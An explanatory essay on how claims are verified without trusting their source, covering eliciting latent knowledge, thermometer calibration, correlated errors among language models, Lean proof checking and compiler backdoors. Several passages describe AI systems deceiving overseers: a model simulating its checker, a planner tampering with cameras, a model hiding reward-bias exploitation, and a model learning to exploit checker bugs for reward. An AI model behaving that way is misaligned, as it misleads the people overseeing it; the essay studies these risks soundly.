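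Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their terms, the model might have learned to be a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents and so answers no, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the screen and so answers yes. On ordinary nights the two give the same answers. If the developers can mark only the questions that people can check, both get full marks, so the developers can't tell from the marks which one they have trained. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a version in which a planner also searches for actions that lead to good camera images, and may find that the easiest way to get them is to tamper with the cameras.

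*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model's own picture of the world. An honest answer can be false, for example when that picture is wrong. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if a model is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also true.

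Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose an engineer checks 100 pieces of code, labels each as correct or faulty, and always misses one type of fault, which occurs in three of them. A model whose outputs are all true will match 97 of the labels, while a model that predicts the engineer's labels will match all 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the checker's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every model that does as well as possible in training will simulate the checker.

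Friedl and colleagues' main theorem concerns a checker who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. An honest model and a simulator of the checker then both get perfect scores. If the training method doesn't favour either one on other grounds, it may produce either. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting the simulator, and it doesn't apply to a method that favours honest models in some other way, such as by using their internal states. Friedl and colleagues also make the problem easier by assuming that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

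There is some reason to think that models contain more than they report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that these estimates improve with size. Researchers have tried several ways to get such knowledge out:

- One is to look for it with classifiers on the model's activations, including some that need no labelled statements. *MechELK* (2026) objects that a well-known method of this kind does worse on problems with many steps, and can't distinguish knowledge that a model is not reporting from knowledge it doesn't have.
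- *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes to tell the model during training how good the checker is, and to vary this. At the end, the user asks for the answer that an ideal checker would approve. Since nobody can supply examples from an ideal checker, the method depends on the model extending the pattern correctly.
- *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, "honest" persona that comments on the model's behaviour. The researchers tried it on a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit certain biases in its rewards and to hide this. The persona detected the behaviour with 96% accuracy. In many cases it even admitted to it in an empty conversation, when asked only to talk about itself.

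The 96% is impressive because an outsider reading the model's answers could not have known about these invented biases. But *Split Personality Training* concedes that the persona partly relies on shortcuts. As with the classifiers, the researchers could calculate the figure only because they already knew the right answers. They would not know them in a warehouse where nobody had noticed the photograph.

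### What a competent agent must have learned

A result about action is more encouraging. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which is good at reaching a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. This resembles the finding that perception becomes more accurate in simulated evolution when it has to serve many purposes. Here it is a theorem, with these conditions:

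- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes.
- The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions available, and always acts in the same way given the same history and goal.
- It can pursue sequences of up to *n* subgoals, where *n* is more than 1, as well as choices between such sequences. On each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *f* times the best possible chance.

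If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

> √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *f*)))

For a probability of one half and a failure rate *f* of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 with 51 subgoals and 0.05 with 201.

The method is to offer the agent bets in the form of goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. The observer tells it either to press the left button and then have the door open at most six times in the next ten pushes, or to press the right button and then have it open more than six times. The left goal has a 35% chance of success and the right goal 65%, so a good agent presses right. If the observer changes "six" to "seven", the chances become 62% and 38%, and it presses left. From the point at which it switches, the observer can infer that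 the door opens about 70% of the time, without looking inside the robot or even watching it push the door.

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Such an agent may know which of two actions is better without registering how likely either is to succeed, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. Their method did work in an experiment on agents that broke one of the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals. It recovered the probabilities of a random environment with 20 states with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that *f* is below one half, and to environments that the agent sees only in part.

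The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds nearly as often as possible. Someone has to establish this without relying on the agent's word, for example by watching what happens. That needn't be circular, since the observer can see whether the door is open without asking the robot. But because the theorem assumes the agent is reliable, it can't provide the first evidence that the agent gets things right.

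It also allows large relative errors for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the permitted error for an agent with 201 subgoals and a failure rate of 10% is about 0.003, or three times the probability. The agent may have learned nothing about whether the event can happen. Someone taping a photograph over a camera might be such an event.

An agent with a perfect model of its environment could still make false statements, because the theorem is about which actions the agent takes to reach its goals. Richens and colleagues say they can't draw deeper conclusions about what an agent knows, or show that it uses the model to plan. If saying "the shelves are full" is one of the agent's actions, whether it says this depends on its goal. An agent that must keep the shelves stocked needs to detect when they are empty. If it must also keep the manager satisfied with its reports,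 it needs to predict what he will believe, and an accurate model of the warehouse and the manager would help it find false reports he won't recognize as false.

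## How instruments were calibrated before there was a standard

A driver can check her fuel gauge against a dipstick she already knows is good, but someone checking a thermometer in the eighteenth century had no reliable instrument to compare it with. The liquid in a thermometer expands as it warms, and evenly spaced marks on the tube give the right temperature only if the liquid expands by the same amount for each degree. Checking whether it does required knowing the true temperature, which people could measure only with a thermometer.

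Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, told this story in a 2004 book. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, explains that nobody can see temperature directly, so people infer it from something they can see, such as the length of a column of mercury. The inference depends on a law connecting length with temperature, and testing that law would require knowing the temperature as well as the length.

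### Fixed points and rival liquids

Instrument makers looked for events that always happen at the same temperature, such as ice melting and water boiling. They could do this without a scale. If the liquid in an unmarked tube returns to the same height every time the tube stands in melting ice, the ice is probably at the same temperature each time.

Boiling water caused more trouble, because water can get hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling. According to the NYU notes, this was easy to prevent by using ordinary water full of dissolved air in a slightly dirty vessel. Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, since the steam's temperature was a good guide to the usual boiling point.

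A maker could then mark 0 at melting ice and 100 at boiling water, and divide the distance between them into equal parts. All such thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because the makers marked them that way, but they disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26, so at most one of these liquids expands evenly.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to find out which thermometer fluid expands evenly with temperature. Mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should give a temperature halfway between them, which was 40 on De Luc's scale of 0 to 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc was delighted with mercury: "Certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers!"

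However, De Luc had assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree at any temperature. If hot water needs more heat per degree, it also gives up more heat as it cools, so the mixture ends up above the halfway temperature. John Dalton thought mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy thought they were cooler. To settle this, they would have had to measure how much heat water needs at each temperature, which requires a thermometer.

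### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, as they must if they all give the true temperature. He called instruments that pass this test "comparable". The test assumes that a thing has only one temperature at a time, but it doesn't assume any theory of heat.

Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass they were made of. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal glass read 360.5°C, and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. The kind of glass noticeably affects the reading because mercury expands only about seven times as much as glass, whereas air expands more than a hundred times as much. For air thermometers, Regnault varied the density of the air instead, and found that two with quite different amounts of air stayed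 within about 0.3°C of each other up to 340°C.

His apparatus contained some mercury thermometers, which he used to correct for air in the thin connecting tubes. This barely made his method circular, because the tubes held little air and stayed fairly cool, so errors in the mercury readings could hardly affect the result.

Two air thermometers could still agree and both be wrong. If air expanded unevenly with temperature, every air thermometer would have the same distortion. Air could have failed Regnault's test, as mercury did, but passing it didn't show that air expands evenly. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out, he could also have kept varying other things, and at some point had to judge that he had done enough. If two types of thermometer had both passed and then disagreed with each other, he couldn't have chosen between them.

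### A definition without a thermometer

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave the question about air a clearer meaning in 1854. He defined temperature using an ideal heat engine that runs without friction or waste. If the engine takes in heat *Q*₁ at temperature *T*₁ and gives out heat *Q*₂ at temperature *T*₂, then

> *T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂

This definition doesn't depend on mercury, air or any other particular substance. Nobody can build such an engine, but thermodynamics implies that a thermometer containing an ideal gas would follow Thomson's scale exactly. It also implies that how much a real gas cools when it passes through a narrow opening indicates how far that gas departs from the ideal. Thomson and James Joule measured this cooling and, according to the NYU notes, concluded that the air thermometer was wrong by about 0.04°C at 40°C and 0.4°C at 300°C.

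They had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, though. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887 by writing the law for a real gas as

> *pv* = (1 − φ)*RT*, where φ = 0.001173 × (*p*/*p*₀) × (*T*₀/*T*)³

Here *p* is the pressure, *v* the volume, *T* the absolute temperature, *R* a constant, *p*₀ standard pressure and *T*₀ the temperature of melting ice. They needed φ to correct the air thermometer, but they needed the correct temperature to calculate φ. So they calculated φ from the uncorrected reading, used it to correct the thermometer, and could then repeat the process with the corrected reading.

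This works because φ is so small. If the uncorrected temperature is wrong by one part in a thousand near the melting point of ice, the calculated φ is wrong by about 0.3%. Since φ is only 0.001173, the corrected temperature is then wrong by about 3.5 parts in a million, provided the formula is right. If the formula were wrong, repeating the calculation would give a precise but wrong temperature. A better check is whether thermometers containing different gases agree after each is corrected. Regnault had found that one containing sulfuric acid differed from an air thermometer by almost 3°C near 320°C, so there was real disagreement to remove.

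### Whether this is a circle or progress

Chang calls this way of working epistemic iteration. People begin with a standard they know may be faulty, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly matched sensations of hot and cold, and later trusted them over those sensations. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermometer shows the opposite. Chang compares using a standard to find its own faults to seeing the scratches on his glasses while wearing them.

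One of Chang's examples shows what repetition can and can't correct. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel he poured them into affected the result. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, then bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment. Suppose the mixture would be at 60° without the vessel's influence, and the vessel contributes a tenth of the final temperature. If the vessel starts at 50°, the mixture comes out at 59°, then 59.9°, then 59.99°. But if the thermometer always reads 2° too high, the readings approach 62°. Repetition removes the vessel's error because changing the vessel's temperature changes the reading, but it can't remove the thermometer's error, which is the same every time.

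Chang does not think such progress brings science closer to the truth in any way we could assess. According to the NYU notes, he measures it by other virtues, such as precision, consistency and scope. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's history but thinks it allows a stronger conclusion. Scientists can choose their theories and units, but they can't choose whether repeated measurements with different methods will settle on the same number. When the measurements do settle, Isaac thinks scientists have found a stable feature of the world, even if their description of it is wrong.

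Isaac seems to be right about thermometers. Regnault wanted instruments that agreed with each other, but that didn't make the mercury thermometers agree. Calibration is circular in that later standards depend on earlier ones, but unlike Roxanne's reading of her own gauge, it can reveal faults in the instrument it started with. It also relies on eyesight throughout.

### The experimenter's regress

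Iteration is harder without even a rough standard to start from. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) recalls that his fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves led him to what he called the experimenter's regress. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but physicists won't know the right result until they have a good detector.

The American physicist Joseph Weber claimed in the late 1960s that large aluminium bars in his laboratory were responding to gravitational waves. Other laboratories built detectors and found nothing. Weber could have been wrong, or their detectors could have been worse than his. They couldn't tell which without already knowing whether there were waves to detect.

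According to Cardiff University's summary of a paper by Collins, most of the negative results were ambivalent, and the dispute ended around 1975 only after Richard Garwin published an unambivalent rejection of Weber's claims and others followed, though it never ended for Weber and his supporters.

Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics, replied in 1994 that calibration can break the regress. Physicists can give a bar a small electrical push of known strength and see whether the detector registers it. They can do this without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, but they have to assume that a gravitational wave would affect the bar in much the same way as the push. According to Cardiff University, Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claims for longer if he had rejected this assumption.

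He could have, but that doesn't make refusal equally reasonable. Physicists knew a good deal about how metal bars vibrate from experiments that had nothing to do with gravitational waves. Weber also had a problem that didn't depend on calibration. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* mentions that critics questioned coincidences between two detectors in data taken four hours apart. A gravitational wave crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, so it couldn't have caused them. If Weber's analysis found them anyway, his other coincidences were suspect too, whether or not gravitational waves exist.

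### Why agreement between unlike methods is evidence

In *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes small dots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope and could have been either parts of the platelet or artefacts of the microscope. *Microscopes* reports that researchers put the platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, then photographed the same squares with an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same places. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but he changed his mind within five minutes of examining the photographs.

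The grid is also a test object whose structure people know in advance, because its makers draw it large in ink and then shrink it photographically. Hacking says he knows the shrinking works because people can check the result with a microscope. This check would be circular if they had only one kind of microscope, but a dozen kinds, using unrelated physical processes, all show the letters the makers drew.

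Agreement between similar microscopes is much weaker evidence, because they can share a defect. Until the 1860s, microscopists seriously debated whether the globules they saw were parts of living tissue, when in fact their instruments had produced them. More microscopes with the same defect would only have produced more sightings of globules.

The same reasoning helped convince physicists that atoms exist. Jean Perrin brought together about a dozen ways of finding Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance called a mole. One used the jittering of tiny grains in water, and another the blue of the sky. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron using drops of oil. Dividing the charge of a mole of electrons by this gives the same number. With modern values:

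> 96,485 coulombs / (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) ≈ 6.02 × 10²³

Isaac notes that all these methods assume that matter consists of particles, so their agreement supports the number more directly than it supports that assumption. *Jean Perrin and the philosophers' stories* (2020) argues that Perrin used the agreement to support both the number and the assumptions behind each method. This seems reasonable, because if there were no particles, it would be very odd for measurements of the sky and of oil drops to give the same number.

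The methods weren't completely independent, however, because Perrin and Millikan both relied on Stokes's formula for the drag on a small sphere moving through a fluid. If the formula had been wrong for very small spheres, it might have distorted both results. According to the Einstein Papers, Perrin checked that the formula held for his particles after critics challenged him.

### Three instruments that agree

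Suppose three instruments each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and all three say yes. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three would be right is 0.9³ = 0.729 and the chance that all three would be wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the odds that they are right are 729 to 1. If they always make the same errors, the second and third add no information, and the odds are 9 to 1.

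Most real cases fall between these. Suppose that on a certain share of occasions something makes all three right or all three wrong, still with a 90% chance of being right, and that their errors are independent the rest of the time.

| Share of occasions with a common cause | Chance all three are right | Chance all three are wrong | Odds that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.729 | 0.001 | 729 to 1 |
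| 1% | 0.731 | 0.002 | 367 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.011 | 68 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.815 | 0.051 | 16 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9 to 1 |

A common cause on only 1% of occasions halves the odds that the shared reading is right. Adding instruments doesn't necessarily help. With a common cause on 10% of occasions, ten instruments that all agree give odds of only about 40 to 1, lower than the odds from three. Ten independent instruments would all be right only 35% of the time, so agreement among all ten makes a common cause more likely.

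It is hard to find out which row of the table applies. Each instrument is 90% accurate in every row, so testing them one at a time can't distinguish the rows. The instruments agree 73.0% of the time in the top row and 73.3% in the next. The rows differ most in how often the instruments are all wrong together, which is once in a thousand readings in the top row and twice in the next. Detecting that difference would take thousands of readings with known answers. Without known answers, the case for independence has to come from knowledge of how the instruments work, which people acquired with other instruments. Hacking, for example, knew that fluorescence and electron transmission are unrelated.

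### How often language models share mistakes

Language models can be tested on many questions with known answers, so researchers can count the mistakes they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

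Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. So we can't safely assume that models from different companies are independent.

Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to allow for this. Each model answers every question five times, and for each pair of models the researchers compare all 25 pairings of their answers. They then compare the pair's agreement on wrong answers with the agreement they would expect from the other models' wrong answers to the same question. This is a better test of whether two models are unusually similar.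 But a mistake that every model tends to make weakens their agreement as evidence just as much as one that two models learned from the same text.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, and the study concludes from this that the models collectively "know" the answers. That conclusion is too generous, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer about 98.7% of the time.

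These shared mistakes matter when researchers use one model to mark another's answers. Suppose the marker gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, the other model gets 700 right, and the marker approves the other's answer whenever the two answers match. If their errors were independent, and they gave the same answer on a third of the questions they both got wrong, the marker would approve 560 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so about 3% of its approvals would be wrong.

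Now suppose both models tend to get the same questions wrong. The marker is right on 660 of the 700 questions that the other model gets right, and both are wrong on 160. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found, the marker approves 96 wrong answers along with the 660 right ones. Nearly 13% of the approved answers are then wrong. Approval is still informative, since 30% of all the model's answers were wrong, but much less so than if the errors were independent.

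The marker would also give the model a score of 75.6% instead of 70%. Suppose a better model gets 900 questions right, including 120 of the 200 that the marker gets wrong. The marker rejects those 120 answers and approves 48 of the model's 100 wrong ones, for a score of 82.8%. The two models truly differ by 20 percentage points, but the marker's scores differ by only about 7. Kim and colleagues found that real models used as markers also overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend measuring these errors separately for each pair of model and marker, using questions with known answers.

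## Outputs that can be checked without trusting their source

One model's approval of another's answer is weak evidence because both can make the same mistake. But some answers come with a way for anyone to confirm them. Pierre de Fermat thought that 4,294,967,297 was prime. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that

> 641 × 6,700,417 = 4,294,967,297

Finding these factors took skill, but a patient schoolchild can check them by multiplying. She has to trust her own arithmetic, but she doesn't need any opinion about the source, whether it was Euler, a language model or Alston's crystal ball.

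Even a very unreliable source can be useful if someone can check its outputs accurately. Suppose a program proposes a million pairs of factors, of which ten are right. Someone who always multiplies correctly will accept those ten and no others. But a checker who wrongly accepts one in every 100,000 bad pairs will accept about ten bad pairs along with the ten good ones, so about half of the pairs she accepts will be wrong.

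If Euler had claimed that the number was prime, no single multiplication could have confirmed it. He would have needed a proof, and readers can also check proofs without trusting whoever wrote them.

### How Lean divides the work

A formal proof spells out every step so fully that a program can check it. People use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, to write and check such proofs. Much of its code helps them find proofs. For example, programs called "tactics" search for missing steps, and a language model can also propose steps. Nobody has to trust the tactics or the model, because they must produce a complete proof, which a much smaller program called the kernel then checks. This meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, which requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small independent program can check.

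Here is a short proof in Lean:

> theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := And.intro h.right h.left

The part before ":=" is the statement. It takes any two propositions *p* and *q*, and a proof *h* that both are true, and claims that *q* and *p* are both true. The rest is the proof. The kernel treats a proposition as a type of object, and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. It checks the theorem like this:

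1. Since *h* proves "*p* and *q*", h.right proves *q* and h.left proves *p*.
2. And.intro takes proofs of two propositions and returns a proof of both together, in the order given. Here it returns a proof of "*q* and *p*".
3. The statement requires a proof of "*q* and *p*", so the kernel accepts the theorem.

If a model had put h.left before h.right, And.intro would have returned a proof of "*p* and *q*". That isn't what the statement requires, so the kernel would have rejected it. A faulty tactic or model can fail to find a proof, but it can't make a correct kernel accept an invalid one.

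### What still has to be trusted

Someone who accepts a theorem because Lean's kernel accepted it still relies on several things:

- *The axioms.* Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. Users can add others, including false ones, but a command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Lean can't prove from its axioms that they are consistent, unless they aren't.
- *The kernel.* A bug could make it accept an invalid proof.
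- *The compiler and the hardware.* The compiler translates the kernel into instructions for a computer, which has to carry them out correctly.
- *The formal statement.* It has to mean what people think it means.

If Lean accepts proofs of two contradictory statements, it can be used to "prove" anything. Suppose it accepts a proof that a piece of text is empty. It follows that either the text is empty or Fermat's Last Theorem is true. If Lean also accepts a proof that the text isn't empty, it follows that the theorem is true. The same reasoning works for any other statement, including false ones.

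Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a false proof that Lean accepted. The proof exploited a mismatch in a function for cutting out pieces of text. For an enormous starting position, Lean's logical definition of the function returned an empty piece, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The proof used an option that lets users settle a step by running compiled code, which means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. The kernel itself was not at fault, and anyone who listed the theorem's axioms would have seen an extra one that revealed the reliance on compiled code.

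The kernel has had bugs too. Lean4Lean is a checker written in Lean so that its developers can prove things about it, and their work uncovered a bug that could have let the kernel accept false theorems (*Lean4Lean*, 2024). Lean (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found another in July 2026 with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel. It didn't affect people who used comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs that might be dishonest.

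A more serious bug appeared a few days later. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually becomes 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. They had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. Lean's developers say that this bug could be exploited even with comparator.

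A second kernel might have caught the error. A presentation by Lean lists several independent kernels and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs that a single kernel would miss. But Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but an unrelated bug made it accept the faulty expression there. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design, so its agreement would have been very little evidence that the proof was correct.

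Independent kernels are still valuable, since the false proof needed a different bug in each. But the odds for three agreeing instruments depended on nobody choosing cases to fool them. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million. If their errors were independent and the invalid proofs came at random, both would accept the same one only once in a trillion. But someone who knows a bug in each can write a proof that exploits both. A model can also find such bugs during training without anyone intending it, if developers reward the model whenever the kernel accepts its proof.

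### Thompson's compiler

Reading the kernel's source code can't rule out every fault, because the computer runs the compiler's translation of it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Someone could alter a compiler so that it inserts a fault whenever it translates a particular program, and people who read that program's source would find nothing wrong.

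They could read the compiler's source too, but developers often build a new version of a compiler with the old one. An altered compiler can insert the alteration into its successor, so the fault can survive even when the source contains no trace of it. Compiling the compiler with itself won't reveal the fault, just as comparing Roxanne's gauge with itself won't reveal that it's bad.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposes using a second compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was built from its own source by a copy of itself:

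1. Compile the suspect's source with the suspect, and confirm that the result is identical to the suspect. An altered compiler can pass this step, but it confirms that this is the right source and that the process is repeatable.
2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. The result won't look like the suspect, because the second compiler translates in its own way. But it should do the same job, because it comes from the same source.
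3. Use this new compiler to compile the suspect's source again.
4. Compare the result with the suspect, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden alteration, it and the compiler from step 2 translate code the same way, so they should produce identical output from the same source. Step 1 showed that the suspect's output is a copy of itself, so the result of step 3 should be identical to the suspect. If the suspect contains a hidden alteration, the result of step 3 will lack it and the two will differ.

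A match shows that the suspect compiler does what its source describes, provided that the second compiler translates that source correctly and doesn't insert the same alteration. The second compiler can be slow or have other faults, as long as they don't affect this translation. The machine that runs the test and compares the files also has to work properly. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the date into its output.

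Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one with a deliberate alteration. A match doesn't show that a compiler is harmless, since its source could contain a visible fault, but it does make reading the source worthwhile. Applying the method to the compiler that built Lean's kernel would again replace trust in one program with trust that two dissimilar programs don't share a fault.

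### Whether it is the right theorem

Even a perfect kernel shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. If someone left out "positive" when writing this in Lean, a program could appear to refute the theorem in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A language model can also rewrite a hard statement as an easier one and prove that instead. The kernel would correctly accept both proofs because their steps are valid.

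A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an OpenAI release from August 2026 with 249 pages of mathematics, all of it backed by Lean proofs that use only the three standard axioms. A reader who trusts Lean can check the formal statements of the ten results instead of the 249 pages.

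A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that people read. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that one of the company's systems had solved a famous problem about the equations for fluid motion. OpenAI provided both a paper and a Lean proof, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two didn't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the kernel's check supports the theorem but gives no reason to trust the paper's argument.

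### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in a post called "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

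For these results, the Lean proofs show that the formal statements follow from the axioms, if the kernel and the computer work properly. They don't show that each statement matches the problem it is supposed to solve, or that the manuscript gives the same argument. They provide no direct evidence about the other 58%, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Infobae reports that OpenAI also corrected other manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about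 the results without a Lean proof.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The number of failures makes no difference to a result with a Lean proof, just as it doesn't matter how many wrong factors someone tried before 641, but it matters a lot for the rest. To take invented figures, suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700, or 74. About a fifth of its 374 convincing proofs are then wrong. If 157 of the correct ones get Lean proofs, the wrong ones make up about a third of the remaining 217. Because wrong proofs can't get Lean proofs, the results that have them aren't a random sample, and success with them wouldn't carry over to the rest.

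No systematic outside check of the whole collection seems to have appeared by late November. Outsiders have confirmed more about two later results. One is OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked whether its formalisation of about a million lines matched the problem. They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

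The other is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, who worked on the proof with the company's model Claude, announced it on 20 November. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and concludes that it could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. That conclusion overlooks the possibility that the formal statement differs from the real problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet reported confirming that the two match. Checking this should be fairly easy, since the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state once Lean has a definition of the function it concerns.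 James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand the proof. So a person can now have very good reason to believe a theorem without following its proof or trusting the model that wrote it.

### Programs and the world

The same method works for software, if someone can write down exactly what a program should do. Testing a sorting program on five lists checks only those five, whereas a proof can cover every list. The specification has to require both that the output be in order and that it contain the same items as the input. If it required only order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

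Claims about the world are harder to check because the specification itself has to be true. Suppose a fuel gauge contains a small computer, and an engineer proves that its program points the needle to "full" exactly when the float sends more than four volts. To prove that the needle points to "full" only when the tank is full, she would also have to assume that the float sends more than four volts only when the tank is full. She could add this assumption as an axiom, and Lean would accept her proof and list the axiom. But Lean's kernel can't check whether the axiom is true. If the float sticks, the axiom is false, and she would have to dip the tank to find out.

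## What test results warrant about a trained system

An engineer who dips the tank checks the gauge against levels she has measured another way. People test trained programs similarly, by asking them questions whose answers are already known. This avoids Roxanne's mistake, because those answers don't come from the program. It also works whatever the program's training rewarded, since a test measures only the outputs.

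### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a company has collected a million questions from its customers and wants to know what share of them a program would answer correctly. It can't mark a million answers, so it draws *n* questions at random and marks those. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that limits how misleading such a sample can be. The chance that the score differs from the true share by *e* or more is at most

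> 2 × exp(−2*ne*²)

To keep this chance down to *d*, the company needs

> *n* ≥ ln(2/*d*) / (2*e*²)

For a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence, *e* is 0.02 and *d* is 0.05, so it needs 3.689/0.0008, or 4,612 questions.

| Margin | Questions for 95% confidence | Questions for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 265 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 6,623 |
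| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 |

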